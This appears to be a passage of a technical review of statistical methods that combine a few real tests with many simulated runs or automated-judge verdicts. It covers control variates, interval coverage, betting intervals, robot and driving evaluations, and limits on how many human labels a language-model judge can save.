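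Training a filter requires labels, just as training a predictor requires pairs. Xu and Sun show that the same labels can both train the filter and correct the estimate if removing any one label hardly changes the fitted model and the filter becomes accurate quickly enough as labels are added. Otherwise the evaluator has to split the labels between the two uses, which leaves fewer for the correction.

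## Building an interval from few real tests

The evaluator uses the paired tests to measure the simulator's error, to choose $\beta$ and sometimes to train a model. The evaluator must also use the same few pairs to estimate the variance needed for an interval. The interval can then be too narrow even if the estimate is unbiased. The usual check on an interval procedure is its *coverage*, the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

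In the worked example with 200 pairs, only the real robot failed on 10% of the tables and only the simulated robot failed on 5%. Suppose these are the true rates, but the evaluator can run only 20 pairs. For simplicity, suppose also that the evaluator uses plain residual correction and has enough simulation-only runs to make the simulated average exact. The interval then depends only on the average residual, whose true value is 0.05. An interval that extends 1.96 estimated standard errors to each side of the observed average contains 0.05 only about 86% of the time. The same method applied to the 20 real outcomes alone gives an interval that contains the true failure rate about 95% of the time.

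The coverage falls because nonzero residuals are rarer than failures. In 12% of such evaluations, the 20 tables include none on which only the real robot fails. The evaluator then has no evidence that the simulator misses failures, and the interval is always too low. In about a third of those cases, all 20 residuals are zero, so the interval has no width. Although the correction makes the estimate more precise, it makes the interval less reliable at this sample size. With 200 pairs, the coverage is close to 95% again.

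Strongly skewed continuous outcomes can cause the same trouble. When most residuals are small and a few are very large, a small sample often contains none of the large ones, so both the average and its calculated error are too small.

### The price of estimating coefficients

Tuning $\beta$ on the pairs adds another source of error. If the paired tables happen to be harder than usual, the evaluator multiplies the extra simulated failures by a coefficient whose value also depends partly on chance. With several proxies, each needs its own coefficient, and each coefficient adds error.

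There is a classical formula for this cost. Suppose that the outcome and $q$ proxies are jointly normal (each has a bell-shaped distribution and they are linearly related), and that the means of the proxies are known. Estimating the $q$ coefficients from $n$ pairs then multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{n-2}{n-q-2}$$

With 20 pairs and five proxies, this factor is $18/13$, or about 1.38, so the variance is 38% higher than with the best coefficients. The correction reduces the variance only if $1.38\,(1-\rho^2)$ is below 1, so $\rho^2$ must be above about 0.28. In general, with $n$ pairs and $q$ proxies, $\rho^2$ must be above $q/(n-2)$.

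Extra proxies can therefore make a small evaluation less precise. With 20 pairs, five proxies that together reach a $\rho^2$ of 0.40 give an estimate with 83% of the variance of one based on real tests alone. If the best proxy reaches 0.35 by itself, using only that proxy lowers the figure to 69%. An evaluator with so few pairs should usually pick one proxy in advance, or use other data to combine several into one prediction.

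The usual variance formula leaves out this cost, and it also makes the residuals look smaller than they are, because the five coefficients have been fitted to the same 20 outcomes. Together, these errors make the calculated standard error about 27% too small in the five-proxy case, so a nominal 95% interval has a coverage of about 85% or a little less. For normal data there is an exact remedy, the textbook interval for the height of a regression line. With one proxy and unlimited simulation it is

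$$\hat\theta \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(\bar G_{\text{pair}}-\bar G_{\text{sim}})^2}{\sum_i (G_i-\bar G_{\text{pair}})^2}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the sum of the squared regression errors divided by $n-2$, and $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. With 20 pairs, $t$ is 2.10 instead of 1.96. The second term under the root grows when the paired tables are unusual, because an error in the coefficient then shifts the estimate more.

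In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu, Lipton and Oberst derive the same penalty for prediction-powered inference. For normal data and unlimited simulation, the tuned estimate has a lower variance than the real tests alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ in absolute value. This agrees with the classical factor for one proxy, which they credit to Lavenberg and Welch (1981). Cross-fitting the coefficient on two halves of the pairs raises the threshold to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, because each coefficient is estimated from half as many pairs.

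| Pairs | One coefficient, same pairs | One coefficient, cross-fitted | Five coefficients, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Each cell gives the smallest useful correlation. Having few simulation-only runs also raises this threshold. With 20 pairs and only 20 simulation-only runs, it is 0.32 instead of 0.24.

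These thresholds are probably too low for data that are far from normal. The researchers drew small samples from a set of protein measurements, using predictions based on AlphaFold that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. Tuning should have helped from about 4 labels, or 8 with cross-fitting, according to the formulas for normal data, but in the experiment it took about 10 and 20. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the researchers give an exact formula for the cross-fitted variance, which the evaluator can compute from assumed error rates of the proxy. In their illustration with 20 labels, those error rates determined whether real data alone, plain correction or tuning was best. With 50 labels, tuning was best over the whole range of error rates they considered plausible.

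For a single tuned coefficient, the loss from a useless proxy is small. With 20 normal pairs and no correlation at all, the variance rises by about 5%, or 11% with cross-fitting. The interval is the greater worry. If the evaluator treats the estimated coefficient as fixed, the usual formula gives a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(Y) - \frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(Y,G)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}\right)$$

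The subtracted term can't be negative, so the calculated interval is always at least as narrow as the one from real tests alone, even when the proxy is random numbers. A narrower interval therefore isn't evidence that the simulator helped. In the protein experiment with 20 labels, the interval that reused the same labels contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than the cross-fitted interval or the one from labels alone.

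Computing $\beta$ on the same pairs also causes more bias when there are few of them. With a pass-or-fail proxy that flags 22% of tables and a regression slope of two thirds, the formula in *No Free Lunch* gives an estimate that is 1.9 points too low with 20 pairs and 0.2 points too low with 200. These figures apply when the evaluator takes the proxy's variance from the large simulated set. Too many simulated failures in the pairs then tend to inflate $\beta$, so the evaluator subtracts too much, and too few tend to shrink it, so the evaluator adds too little. Taking the variance from the pairs removes this bias almost entirely for a pass-or-fail proxy, because the method is then post-stratification. Cross-fitting removes it for any proxy.

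### Ways to build the interval

The *normal approximation* used so far relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The interval's coverage approaches the stated level as $n$ grows but is not guaranteed for any particular $n$. Luo and colleagues allow this interval in *Sim2Val* and note that it is typically the narrowest.

With the *bootstrap*, the evaluator draws 20 pairs at random from the 20 observed ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes everything, including $\beta$. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. This range reflects the uncertainty in the coefficient and some of the skew. If several trials share a table, the evaluator has to draw whole tables, and if simulation-only runs are scarce, they need to be resampled too. But the bootstrap can't produce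 a kind of result that is missing from the sample. In the 20-pair example, the interval misses the true risk in the same 12% of evaluations in which no table shows only the real robot failing, so its coverage can't exceed 88%.

*Chebyshev's inequality* gives a much wider interval that holds for any distribution with a known variance. The probability of an error larger than $k$ standard errors is at most $1/k^2$, so a 95% interval extends $1/\sqrt{0.05}$, or 4.47, standard errors to each side. The evaluator has only an estimate of the variance, though, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the 20-pair example, the coverage is about 96%, because the interval fails only when all the residuals are zero. With 10 pairs that happens 20% of the time, and the coverage drops to about 80%.

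Some intervals are valid for every sample size if the outcome lies between known limits. The oldest well-known one comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For an outcome between 0 and 1, it extends $\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$ to each side of the average, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate, such as 0.05. Its width depends on the outcome's range, not on its variance. It doesn't help here because the residual ranges from −1 to 1, so the plain correction doubles the width however good the simulator is.

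*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs intervals that keep the guarantee but adapt to the variance. For each candidate value of the true mean, the evaluator imagines betting against it at odds that would be fair if it were correct. Suppose 6 of 20 real tests are failures and the candidate failure rate is 65%. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets half that the true rate is lower and half that it is higher. For one choice of bet size, each success multiplies the "lower" half by 1.65 and each failure multiplies it by 0.65. After 14 successes and 6 failures, that half has grown from 0.5 units to about 42.

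If the rate really were 65%, the bets would be fair, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 would be at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval therefore excludes 65%. For a candidate of 50%, the same kind of bet ends with 2.3 units, so 50% stays in the interval. The interval consists of all the candidates for which the evaluator's bets fail to reach 20 units. The evaluator may change the stake from one test to the next, as long as each stake depends only on earlier results. Good strategies set the stakes from the variance seen so far. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding interval is a special case of betting.

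Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that, for large samples, a simple interval related to this one extends about 2.72 standard errors to each side at the 95% level. In their simulations, the betting intervals were usually narrower, especially for skewed outcomes with little variance. The following table shows the results of each method on the worked example with 200 pairs and 10,000 simulation-only runs. The last two columns give the distance in percentage points from the estimate to each end of a 95% interval.

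| Method | Standard errors at 95% | At 99.99% | Real tests alone | Plain correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.96 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Betting (large-sample figure) | 2.72 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Chebyshev | 4.47 | 100 | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| Hoeffding | ignores the variance | ignores the variance | 9.6 | about 19 |

At 95% confidence, a guaranteed interval is roughly 40% wider than a normal one, and matching the normal interval's width would take about 1.9 times as many real tests. The planning formula of Chen and colleagues assumes a normal interval, so an evaluator who plans with it but reports a betting interval needs roughly 60% more tests for the same 80% chance of detecting a difference. At very high confidence levels, the betting interval needs relatively few extra tests, while Chebyshev's interval becomes useless.

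Betting intervals require outcomes with lower and upper limits, such as pass-or-fail results or scores. The distance to the nearest vehicle may have no upper limit. The evaluator can cap it at, say, 50 metres, but then the estimate is of the average capped distance. For pass-or-fail results from real tests alone, the evaluator can also use exact intervals based on the binomial distribution, which are the fair comparison for any combined method.

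Another version of the betting interval, called a *confidence sequence*, stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever the team stops testing. This matters in robotics, where a team may stop because the interval seems narrow enough or the robot breaks. Ordinary intervals lose coverage when the results determine the stopping point. A confidence sequence avoids this but is wider at any given sample size.

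### SureSim: guaranteed intervals for robot arms

Badithela and colleagues built their method, SureSim, around the betting interval because of its guarantee. Their main version turns each scenario into one number. For a simulation-only scenario, this is the simulated score, and for a paired scenario, it is the simulated score plus $(n+N)/n$ times the residual. The average of these numbers is the corrected estimate, and the method computes a single betting interval from them. With 60 pairs and 700 simulation-only scenarios, the multiplier is 12.7, so the numbers can range from about −13 to 14. A Hoeffding interval over that range would be wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. A betting interval can be narrower because nearly all the numbers are close together.

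The two-stage version computes separate betting intervals for the average residual and the simulated average, then adds them. It gives about 90% of the allowed error rate to the residual, which is harder to estimate. Its intervals were wider and needed many more simulations to narrow.

In the experiments, a Franka robot arm had to pick up an object and place it on a plate or in a box. The team tested two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The team trained it on 200 demonstrations with a tomato and tested it on other objects. The second was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model that the team fine-tuned on seven objects. A real trial scored 0 if the arm never grasped the object, 1 for complete success, and between 0 and 1 for partial success.

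For each analysis, the researchers drew 60 pairs at random from results on their bank of about 120 real objects and built 90% intervals. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. To measure how many real tests the combined method saved, they added real tests to a betting interval based on real tests alone until it was narrower than the combined one.

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of residuals | Real trials saved |
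|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 simulation-only scenarios narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Each pair averaged five real trials, so this evaluation took 300 robot runs. In the last case, $\pi_0$ scored 0.983 on average, which left little variation to predict, and the residuals varied twice as much as the real scores.

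The guarantee eliminated much of the possible gain. The residual variance for the diffusion policy is about half the variance of the real scores, so by the large-sample formula the correction should have saved nearly half of the real trials. A normal interval would have narrowed by about 25%, from about 0.14 to 0.10, whereas SureSim's narrowed by 14%. The residual's wider range is a likely reason, because a betting interval from few tests must allow for extreme values that haven't appeared in the tests.

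**Coverage of control-variate intervals.** A real robot's true average score is unknown, so nobody can check coverage on it directly. Badithela and colleagues therefore used one simulator in place of reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. They compared SureSim with the control-variate interval from *Sim2Val*, which puts an estimated variance into Chebyshev's inequality. SureSim kept its coverage throughout. At the 90% level, the control-variate interval could be narrow, but its coverage fell as the number of simulation-only runs grew. In artificial data with 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.97 and up to 10,000 further runs, it lost coverage in the same settings where it was narrower than SureSim's, except at the 99% level.

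This result is surprising, because a 90% Chebyshev interval is nearly twice as wide as a normal one. If the errors are roughly normal, coverage falls below 90% only when the calculated variance is less than about a quarter of the true variance. The researchers attribute the low coverage to bias from reusing the pairs, but that bias should be small with 100 pairs. The cause may instead be the formula's use of $1-\rho^2$, which is only 0.06 at a correlation of 0.97. Overestimating $\rho^2$ by 6% would then make the calculated variance almost zero when simulated runs are plentiful. Such an overestimate can occur if the covariance is computed from the pairs and the proxy's variance from the larger set. With few simulation-only runs, the factor $N/(n+N)$ keeps the calculated variance away from zero, which would explain why coverage fell as runs were added. An evaluator can avoid this problem by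 computing the variance of $Y-\beta G$ directly on the pairs.

SureSim's guarantee doesn't cover the mismatch between the real objects and the separate repository of extra simulated ones. For $\pi_0$ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The correction lowers the estimate by nearly all of this gap, from 0.825 to about 0.78. These are averages over 100 draws, so an unlucky draw of 60 objects from the bank of real objects can't explain the gap. The bank may be easier than a typical set of kitchen objects, in which case the correction is right, or the extra objects may be unlike those the researchers care about. The researchers show that the two sets of simulated scores have similar histograms, but this doesn't rule out a shift of about 0.05, which the interval doesn't account for.

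### Switching the correction off

When the correlation looks weak, the obvious response is to ignore the simulator. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method for training robots. The method uses a simulator as a control variate to reduce the noise in each training update, and sets the coefficient to zero unless the data pass two checks. A 90% interval for the coefficient or the correlation must exclude zero, and the correction must reduce the variance in the sample. On the real robot, with four trials per update, the team considered the bootstrap too unstable for these checks and pooled the correlations from recent updates instead.

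In a simulated walking task, every version without these checks increased the variance in most training steps, sometimes more than a thousandfold, while the full method did so in only a small fraction of steps. The checks suit training, where a wrong decision makes only one update noisy. An evaluator who must report an interval has a further problem, because they use the same pairs to decide whether to apply the correction and to calculate the interval's width.

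If the true correlation is zero and there are 20 pairs, a check at the 90% level will wrongly keep the correction 10% of the time. In those cases the sample correlation must be at least 0.38, so the calculated variance is at least 14% lower than for the real tests alone, although the true variance is no lower. Computing both intervals and reporting the narrower one is worse, because it tends to select the variance that the evaluator has underestimated. The check would also switch off a useful correction about a quarter of the time when the true correlation is 0.5.

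With a single tuned coefficient, turning the correction off prevents only a small loss, so leaving it on is reasonable if the interval accounts for error in estimating the coefficient. Turning it off matters more with several proxies or with plain correction, which can double the variance. The evaluator can then base the decision on earlier pairs or a pilot left out of the final estimate. Cross-fitting also works, because the evaluator can use one half of the pairs to decide whether to set the coefficient for the other half to zero.

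SureSim has a hedged version that uses both the combined interval and the real-only interval, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between them. It assigns three quarters of the allowed error rate to the combined interval and one quarter to the real-only interval. The true value then lies in both intervals at least as often as the stated level requires, so the evaluator can report their overlap. For a 90% interval in large samples, the overlap is about 5% wider than the unhedged SureSim interval when the simulator is good, and at most about 21% wider than the real-only interval alone when the simulator is useless.

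### What to report

A reader can't judge a combined estimate from the interval alone. For the worked example with 200 pairs, a sufficient report would contain the following:

| Item | Example | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tests, $n$ | 200 tables, one real trial each | Whether repeated trials on one object count as separate tests |
| Simulation-only runs, $N$ | 10,000 | Whether more simulation would have helped |
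| Correlation, $\rho$, with its uncertainty | 0.63 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.71) | Whether the gain could be mostly luck |
| Coefficient, $\beta$ | 0.65, estimated from the same pairs | Whether the interval should allow for tuning |
| Selection of tests | Random draw from one list; number of tests fixed in advance | Whether the correction applies to the target distribution |
| Interval method | Normal approximation, 95% | Whether the coverage is guaranteed or approximate |
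| Real tests alone | 30.0% (23.6% to 36.4%) | What the evaluator knew without the simulator |
| Combined estimate | 28.0% (23.0% to 33.0%) | How far the simulator moved and narrowed the result |

The evaluator should also list any proxies, coefficients or switching rules that the team tried and dropped, because choosing among them on the same pairs narrows the interval, just as choosing whether to correct does. The real-only result should use the best available method at the same confidence level. A combined betting interval that is narrower than a real-only betting interval may still be wider than an exact binomial interval from the same real tests.

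## How much real testing is saved for average metrics

The number of real tests that a working simulator or automated judge saves depends on how closely its results correlate with real ones, which only experiments can show. Published savings range from almost none for a walking robot to nearly sixfold for measuring the gap between a self-driving car and the nearest vehicle.

Researchers report these savings in three ways that are easy to confuse. With unlimited simulation and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, the correction removes 40% of the variance. This means the evaluator can reach the same precision with 40% fewer real tests, or keep the existing tests and get the precision that 67% more would give without the correction. When simulation-only runs are limited, the share of variance removed no longer equals the share of tests saved.

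### Sim2Val on driving software and a four-legged robot

**Closed-loop and open-loop driving simulations.** Luo and colleagues began with nuPlan, a public benchmark for driving software, and used no real vehicle. The measurement that took more computation was a closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to the vehicle. The proxy was an open-loop simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths regardless of what the vehicle does. The software under test was a simple rule-based planner that adjusts the vehicle's speed to the traffic ahead.

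For scenes at intersections, the researchers had 565 pairs and up to 1,320 further open-loop runs. They estimated the average distance between the vehicle's path and the recorded one, and how often the vehicle came within one second of a collision. The open-loop results alone removed up to 22% of the variance, and the neural network described earlier removed up to 35%. Even a perfect proxy could have removed only 70%, because there were just over twice as many extra runs as pairs.

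The network raised the correlation at intersections even when Luo and colleagues trained it only on pairs from other kinds of scene. This left all 565 pairs available for the estimate.

In scenes near long vehicles, the correlation for the path error was already 0.79 without the network. With 1,669 extra open-loop runs, 350 pairs gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop runs alone, or 51% fewer closed-loop runs. The researchers report that the network raised the correlation to 0.83 and reduced the requirement to 303 pairs, or 58% fewer. The 58% figure excludes the pairs used to train the network. In their chart for this metric and kind of scene, they used 143 of the 715 pairs for training. Including those brings the total to 446, more than the 350 needed without a network. This is consistent with the chart, where the direct correction did better until the number of open-loop runs became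 much larger.

Both measurements are computer runs, so using 51% fewer closed-loop runs may not save money. By the cost condition given earlier, when the correlation is 0.79, there is a saving only if a closed-loop run costs at least four times as much as an open-loop run. For the near-collision rate at intersections, where the correlation was about 0.43, it has to cost about 20 times as much.

The most impressive results come from a vehicle on real roads. The team used the reconstruction simulator described earlier to replay two seconds of each recorded event, then let the same driving policy control the simulated vehicle for eight seconds. They compared the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre between the simulated and real drives.

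| Events | Metric | Pairs | Extra simulations | Real-only estimate | Combined estimate | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | Nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 10.56 | 9.59 | 82.9% |
| Intersections | Lane centre | 138 | 781 | 0.707 | 0.692 | 81.7% |
| Curvy roads | Nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 10.77 | 11.94 | 69.5% |
| Curvy roads | Lane centre | 75 | 423 | 0.638 | 0.665 | 74.3% |

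For the nearest vehicle at intersections, the standard error fell from 1.02 to 0.42 (presumably metres), and Luo and colleagues calculate that real tests alone would have needed 807 events to match the precision of the 138 pairs. Both combined nearest-vehicle estimates differed from the real-only average by about one of its standard errors, a plausible difference given chance variation in the sample of real events.

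Two of the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The researchers report a correlation of 0.995 for the nearest vehicle at intersections, which by their formula would make the pairs equivalent to about 870 real events. The figure of 807 follows from the 82.9% instead and corresponds to a correlation of 0.988.

The other discrepancy, for lane centring on curvy roads, is larger. The published variances are 0.0038 without the simulator and 0.0003 with it, a reduction of about 92%, but the stated reduction is 74.3%. Rounding can't explain the difference. The 92% figure isn't believable either, because with 75 pairs and 423 extra runs even a perfect simulator could remove only 85% of the variance. A combined variance of 0.0010 would match the stated percentage, so the 0.0003 is probably a mistake, perhaps copied from the intersection row, which has the same value.

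The third experiment, on a four-legged robot, gives a much weaker result. The outcome was how far the robot's velocity departed from the command over two seconds, and the team added 400 simulations to the 200 pairs. The raw simulator's correlation was only 0.07, so it reduced the variance from 2.048 to 2.041 (in units of $10^{-5}$), about 0.3%. The trained predictor reduced it to 1.931 with 50 training pairs and 1.926 with 40.

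Luo and colleagues state that real tests alone would have needed 38% more trials to reach 1.926. But variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, and $2.048/1.926$ is 1.063, so about 6% more would have been enough, or 213 trials instead of 200. The 38% seems to come from their formula, by which 145 pairs match 200 real trials at the trained predictor's correlation of 0.62, since $200/145$ is 1.38. That calculation leaves out the 50 pairs used for training, which bring the total to 195 real trials to match 200. The 38% would be right if the predictor were trained on data that required no new real trials, such as pairs from an earlier policy, and still reached a correlation of 0.62.

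Simulated tests were hardly needed to estimate this robot's average relative error. The average was about 0.48, and the 200 real trials alone estimated it with a standard error of 0.0045, or about 1% of its value.

All these estimates of savings come from the variance formula, because nobody knows the true averages. In tests of language models where thousands of human labels already exist, an evaluator can check the savings directly by hiding most of the labels and trying to recover the full average from the rest.

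### Automated judges of language models

Companies often compare two language models by estimating a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which people prefer one model's answer to the other's, with ties counting as half. Here, a human preference is the real outcome and an automated judge's verdict is the proxy. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) measured how many human labels such a judge can save.

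They used two public datasets of human preferences, one with about 33,000 from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 models, and one with about 3,400 from MT Bench, covering six. The judges were GPT-4 and three much smaller *reward models*, which give each answer a score meant to predict how much people will like it. The researchers converted the scores of the two answers into a probability that people would prefer the first. For every pair of language models with at least 100 human labels, they computed $\rho^2$ between the judge and the humans, then averaged over the pairs. When judge verdicts are plentiful, this average is the share of human labels saved.

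| Judge | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Implied correlation | Labels saved, MT Bench | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 0.33 | 5.7% | 0.24 |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 0.29 | 7.5% | 0.27 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 0.35 | 9.6% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 0.35 | 11.9% | 0.34 |
| GRM-2B, trained further | 17.1% | 0.41 | 10.9% | 0.33 |
| Skywork-8B, trained further | 24.8% | 0.50 | 12.6% | 0.35 |

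An unmodified judge therefore saved at most about one label in eight. Further training on human preferences roughly tripled the saving for Skywork-8B on Chatbot Arena. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate version of the reward model for each language model, leaving out every comparison that involved that language model, so the gain carried over to models the judge had not seen. But the training relied on many existing human labels from the same collection, which an evaluator with a new kind of task won't have.

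The predicted savings matched the actual ones. The researchers treated the average of all the human labels for a pair of models as the truth, repeatedly drew smaller samples of labels, and measured the squared error of the human-only and combined estimates over 1,000 repetitions. When they rescaled the human-only error curve by the predicted saving, it overlapped the combined curve. GPT-4's verdicts without human correction had a much larger error, although GPT-4 was among the judges that saved the most labels when combined with human ones.

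The expensive rater can also be a machine. When GPT-4 replaced the human raters, the same small reward models reduced the number of GPT-4 verdicts needed by 14 to 23%. GRM-2B, for example, saved 22.8% on Chatbot Arena, about twice its saving in human labels. But this procedure estimates how often GPT-4 prefers an answer, so it doesn't correct for any difference between GPT-4 and human judgement. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* extends the idea to any pair of cheap and expensive raters, such as one model run with less and more reasoning. According to the paper, whether combining them helps depends on the cheap rater's overall error, the variance of the expensive rater's scores, and the uneven errors mentioned earlier.

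*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) summarises several other studies that found gains of a similar size. In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues gained only about 10% in data efficiency by correcting the automatic text metrics of that time. Later work with language models as judges, including *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), rarely raised the effective sample size by more than 50% and never by 100%. A 50% gain saves a third of the labels. Newer judges don't necessarily do better. In a 2026 experiment by Xu and Sun, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.18 with human choices, which would save about 3% of the labels before filtering.

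When savings are this small, evaluators have reason to worry about losing precision. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) studies how to decide whether a model meets a required standard. Its method adjusts how much it relies on the judge as evidence of the judge's accuracy accumulates, and returns to using only real data when the judge is poor. Under mild conditions, and if the evaluator tolerates only a small risk of a wrong approval, the method needs on average no more real data than either a real-only test or one that always relies on the judge. It does not guarantee any particular saving.

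### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Companies most need cheap evaluation for their newest models, which may be better than any model available to judge them. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this situation the correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

They consider a test in which each answer is either right or wrong. Let $b$ be the share of answers the evaluated model gets right, and let $A$ be the share of answers on which the judge's verdict agrees with the truth. The theorem assumes that $A$ is at least one half and at most $b$, so the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model does.

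The argument has two parts. The first is that no correction can do better than the tuned coefficient. Three quantities are unknown: the model's accuracy, the judge's pass rate on right answers and its fail rate on wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues calculate how much information the labelled and unlabelled answers carry about all three. A standard result, the Cramér–Rao bound, converts this into the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can have, which equals the variance of the tuned estimate. With unlimited verdicts, the share of labels saved is therefore at most $\rho^2$.

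The remaining task is to show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. The original proof for pass-or-fail judges searches through all possible error rates, but the appendix also contains a shorter argument, designed for judges that give probabilities:

1. The judge sorts the answers into two groups, "pass" and "fail". If a share $x$ of the answers in a group is really right, the variance that remains within the group is $x(1-x)$.
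2. Suppose somebody guesses whether each answer in that group is right by tossing a coin that comes up "right" with probability $x$. The guess will be wrong with probability $2x(1-x)$, exactly twice the remaining variance.
3. Let $D$ be the error rate of these guesses over both groups. The average remaining variance is then $D/2$.
4. If the judge's own verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model is, so are these guesses, and $D$ is at least $1-b$. Dorner and colleagues prove this step algebraically.
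5. The total variance of the outcome is $b(1-b)$. The share that remains after using the judge is therefore at least

$$\frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)} = \frac{1}{2b}$$

The correction can remove only the rest, so

$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \frac{1}{2b} < \frac{1}{2}$$

The limit approaches one half only for a nearly perfect model. It is 44% for a model with 90% accuracy, 37.5% for one with 80%, and 17% for one with 60%.

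Most judges will fall well short even of these figures, because agreement says little about how much a judge can save. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Each of these three judges agrees with the truth on 900 answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers marked wrong (of 100) | Right answers marked wrong (of 900) | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 100 | 44% |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 20% |
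| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In Xu and Sun's experiment, the judge's agreement of 72% was below GPT-4's win rate of 76%, so the theorem applies and the saving can be at most 34%. That limit is about ten times the saving that the judge's correlation allowed.

The saving is especially small when the judge grades against its own answers and the new model is strictly better, meaning it is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too. On questions with two options, the new model then disagrees with the judge only where the judge is wrong, so every answer the judge marks wrong is actually right, and a better model gets a lower score. An evaluator can still use these verdicts with a negative coefficient, but Dorner and colleagues show that they save at most one ninth of the labels.

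The researchers showed this reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They took a Claude model's answers, corrected some of the mistakes to create fictitious better models, and used GPT-4's answers as the answer key. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, yet it ranked the improved versions in the wrong order. An artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, preserved the ranking of real models almost perfectly. An evaluator who needs only a ranking should therefore check whether the judge's errors depend on which model it is judging.

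On real benchmark results from 2024, the savings stayed below one half in almost every case. On MMLU, they exceeded one half only when the best models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings were often much smaller than the limit, even when a stronger model judged a weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict consistently increased the savings. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, this change raised the saving slightly above one half for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

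### When the limit does not apply

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more than half the labels. Dorner and colleagues extend their theorem to a judge that makes at least $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Such a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most $2/\varepsilon$. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

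This can happen even with frontier models when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. It can also happen when companies evaluate the small, cheap models they use in many applications. The condition compares two percentages rather than two abilities, so the theorem applies if a model answers safely 95% of the time and a judge tells safe answers from unsafe ones with 95% accuracy overall, even though answering safely and judging safety are different skills.

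For win rates between well-matched models, the theorem has little to say. A model that wins half its comparisons has $b = 0.5$, and any judge better than a coin toss agrees with people more often than that. The size of the saving then follows from the agreement directly. If people and the judge each prefer either model about half the time and there are no ties,

$$\rho^2 = (2A-1)^2$$

Agreement of 70% saves 16% of the labels, 80% saves 36%, and 85% saves 49%. Dorner and colleagues quote 85% agreement between the MT Bench judge and human experts. In their own analysis of MT Bench, GPT-4 saved nearly half of the labels for some models.

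Zhou and colleagues found an average saving of only 11.9% with the same judge and benchmark. The two studies defined the real outcome differently. Dorner and colleagues used the experts' majority vote, discarded ties, and pooled each model's comparisons with all its opponents. Voting removes some of the disagreement between individual people. Pooling probably also raises the correlation, because both GPT-4 and the experts can tell a strong opponent from a weak one. Zhou and colleagues compared two models at a time and counted ties. This is a harder test for the judge, but it is closer to what a company wants to know when it compares two particular models.

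The theorem also assumes that the evaluator labels a uniform random sample of answers. Choosing the sample more cleverly or correcting each subject separately might save more, since a judge that is worse overall may be better in some subjects. Such gains seem to be rare. When Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects and had GPT-4 judge two stronger models, the saving was below one half in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4 instead, the saving exceeded one half in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

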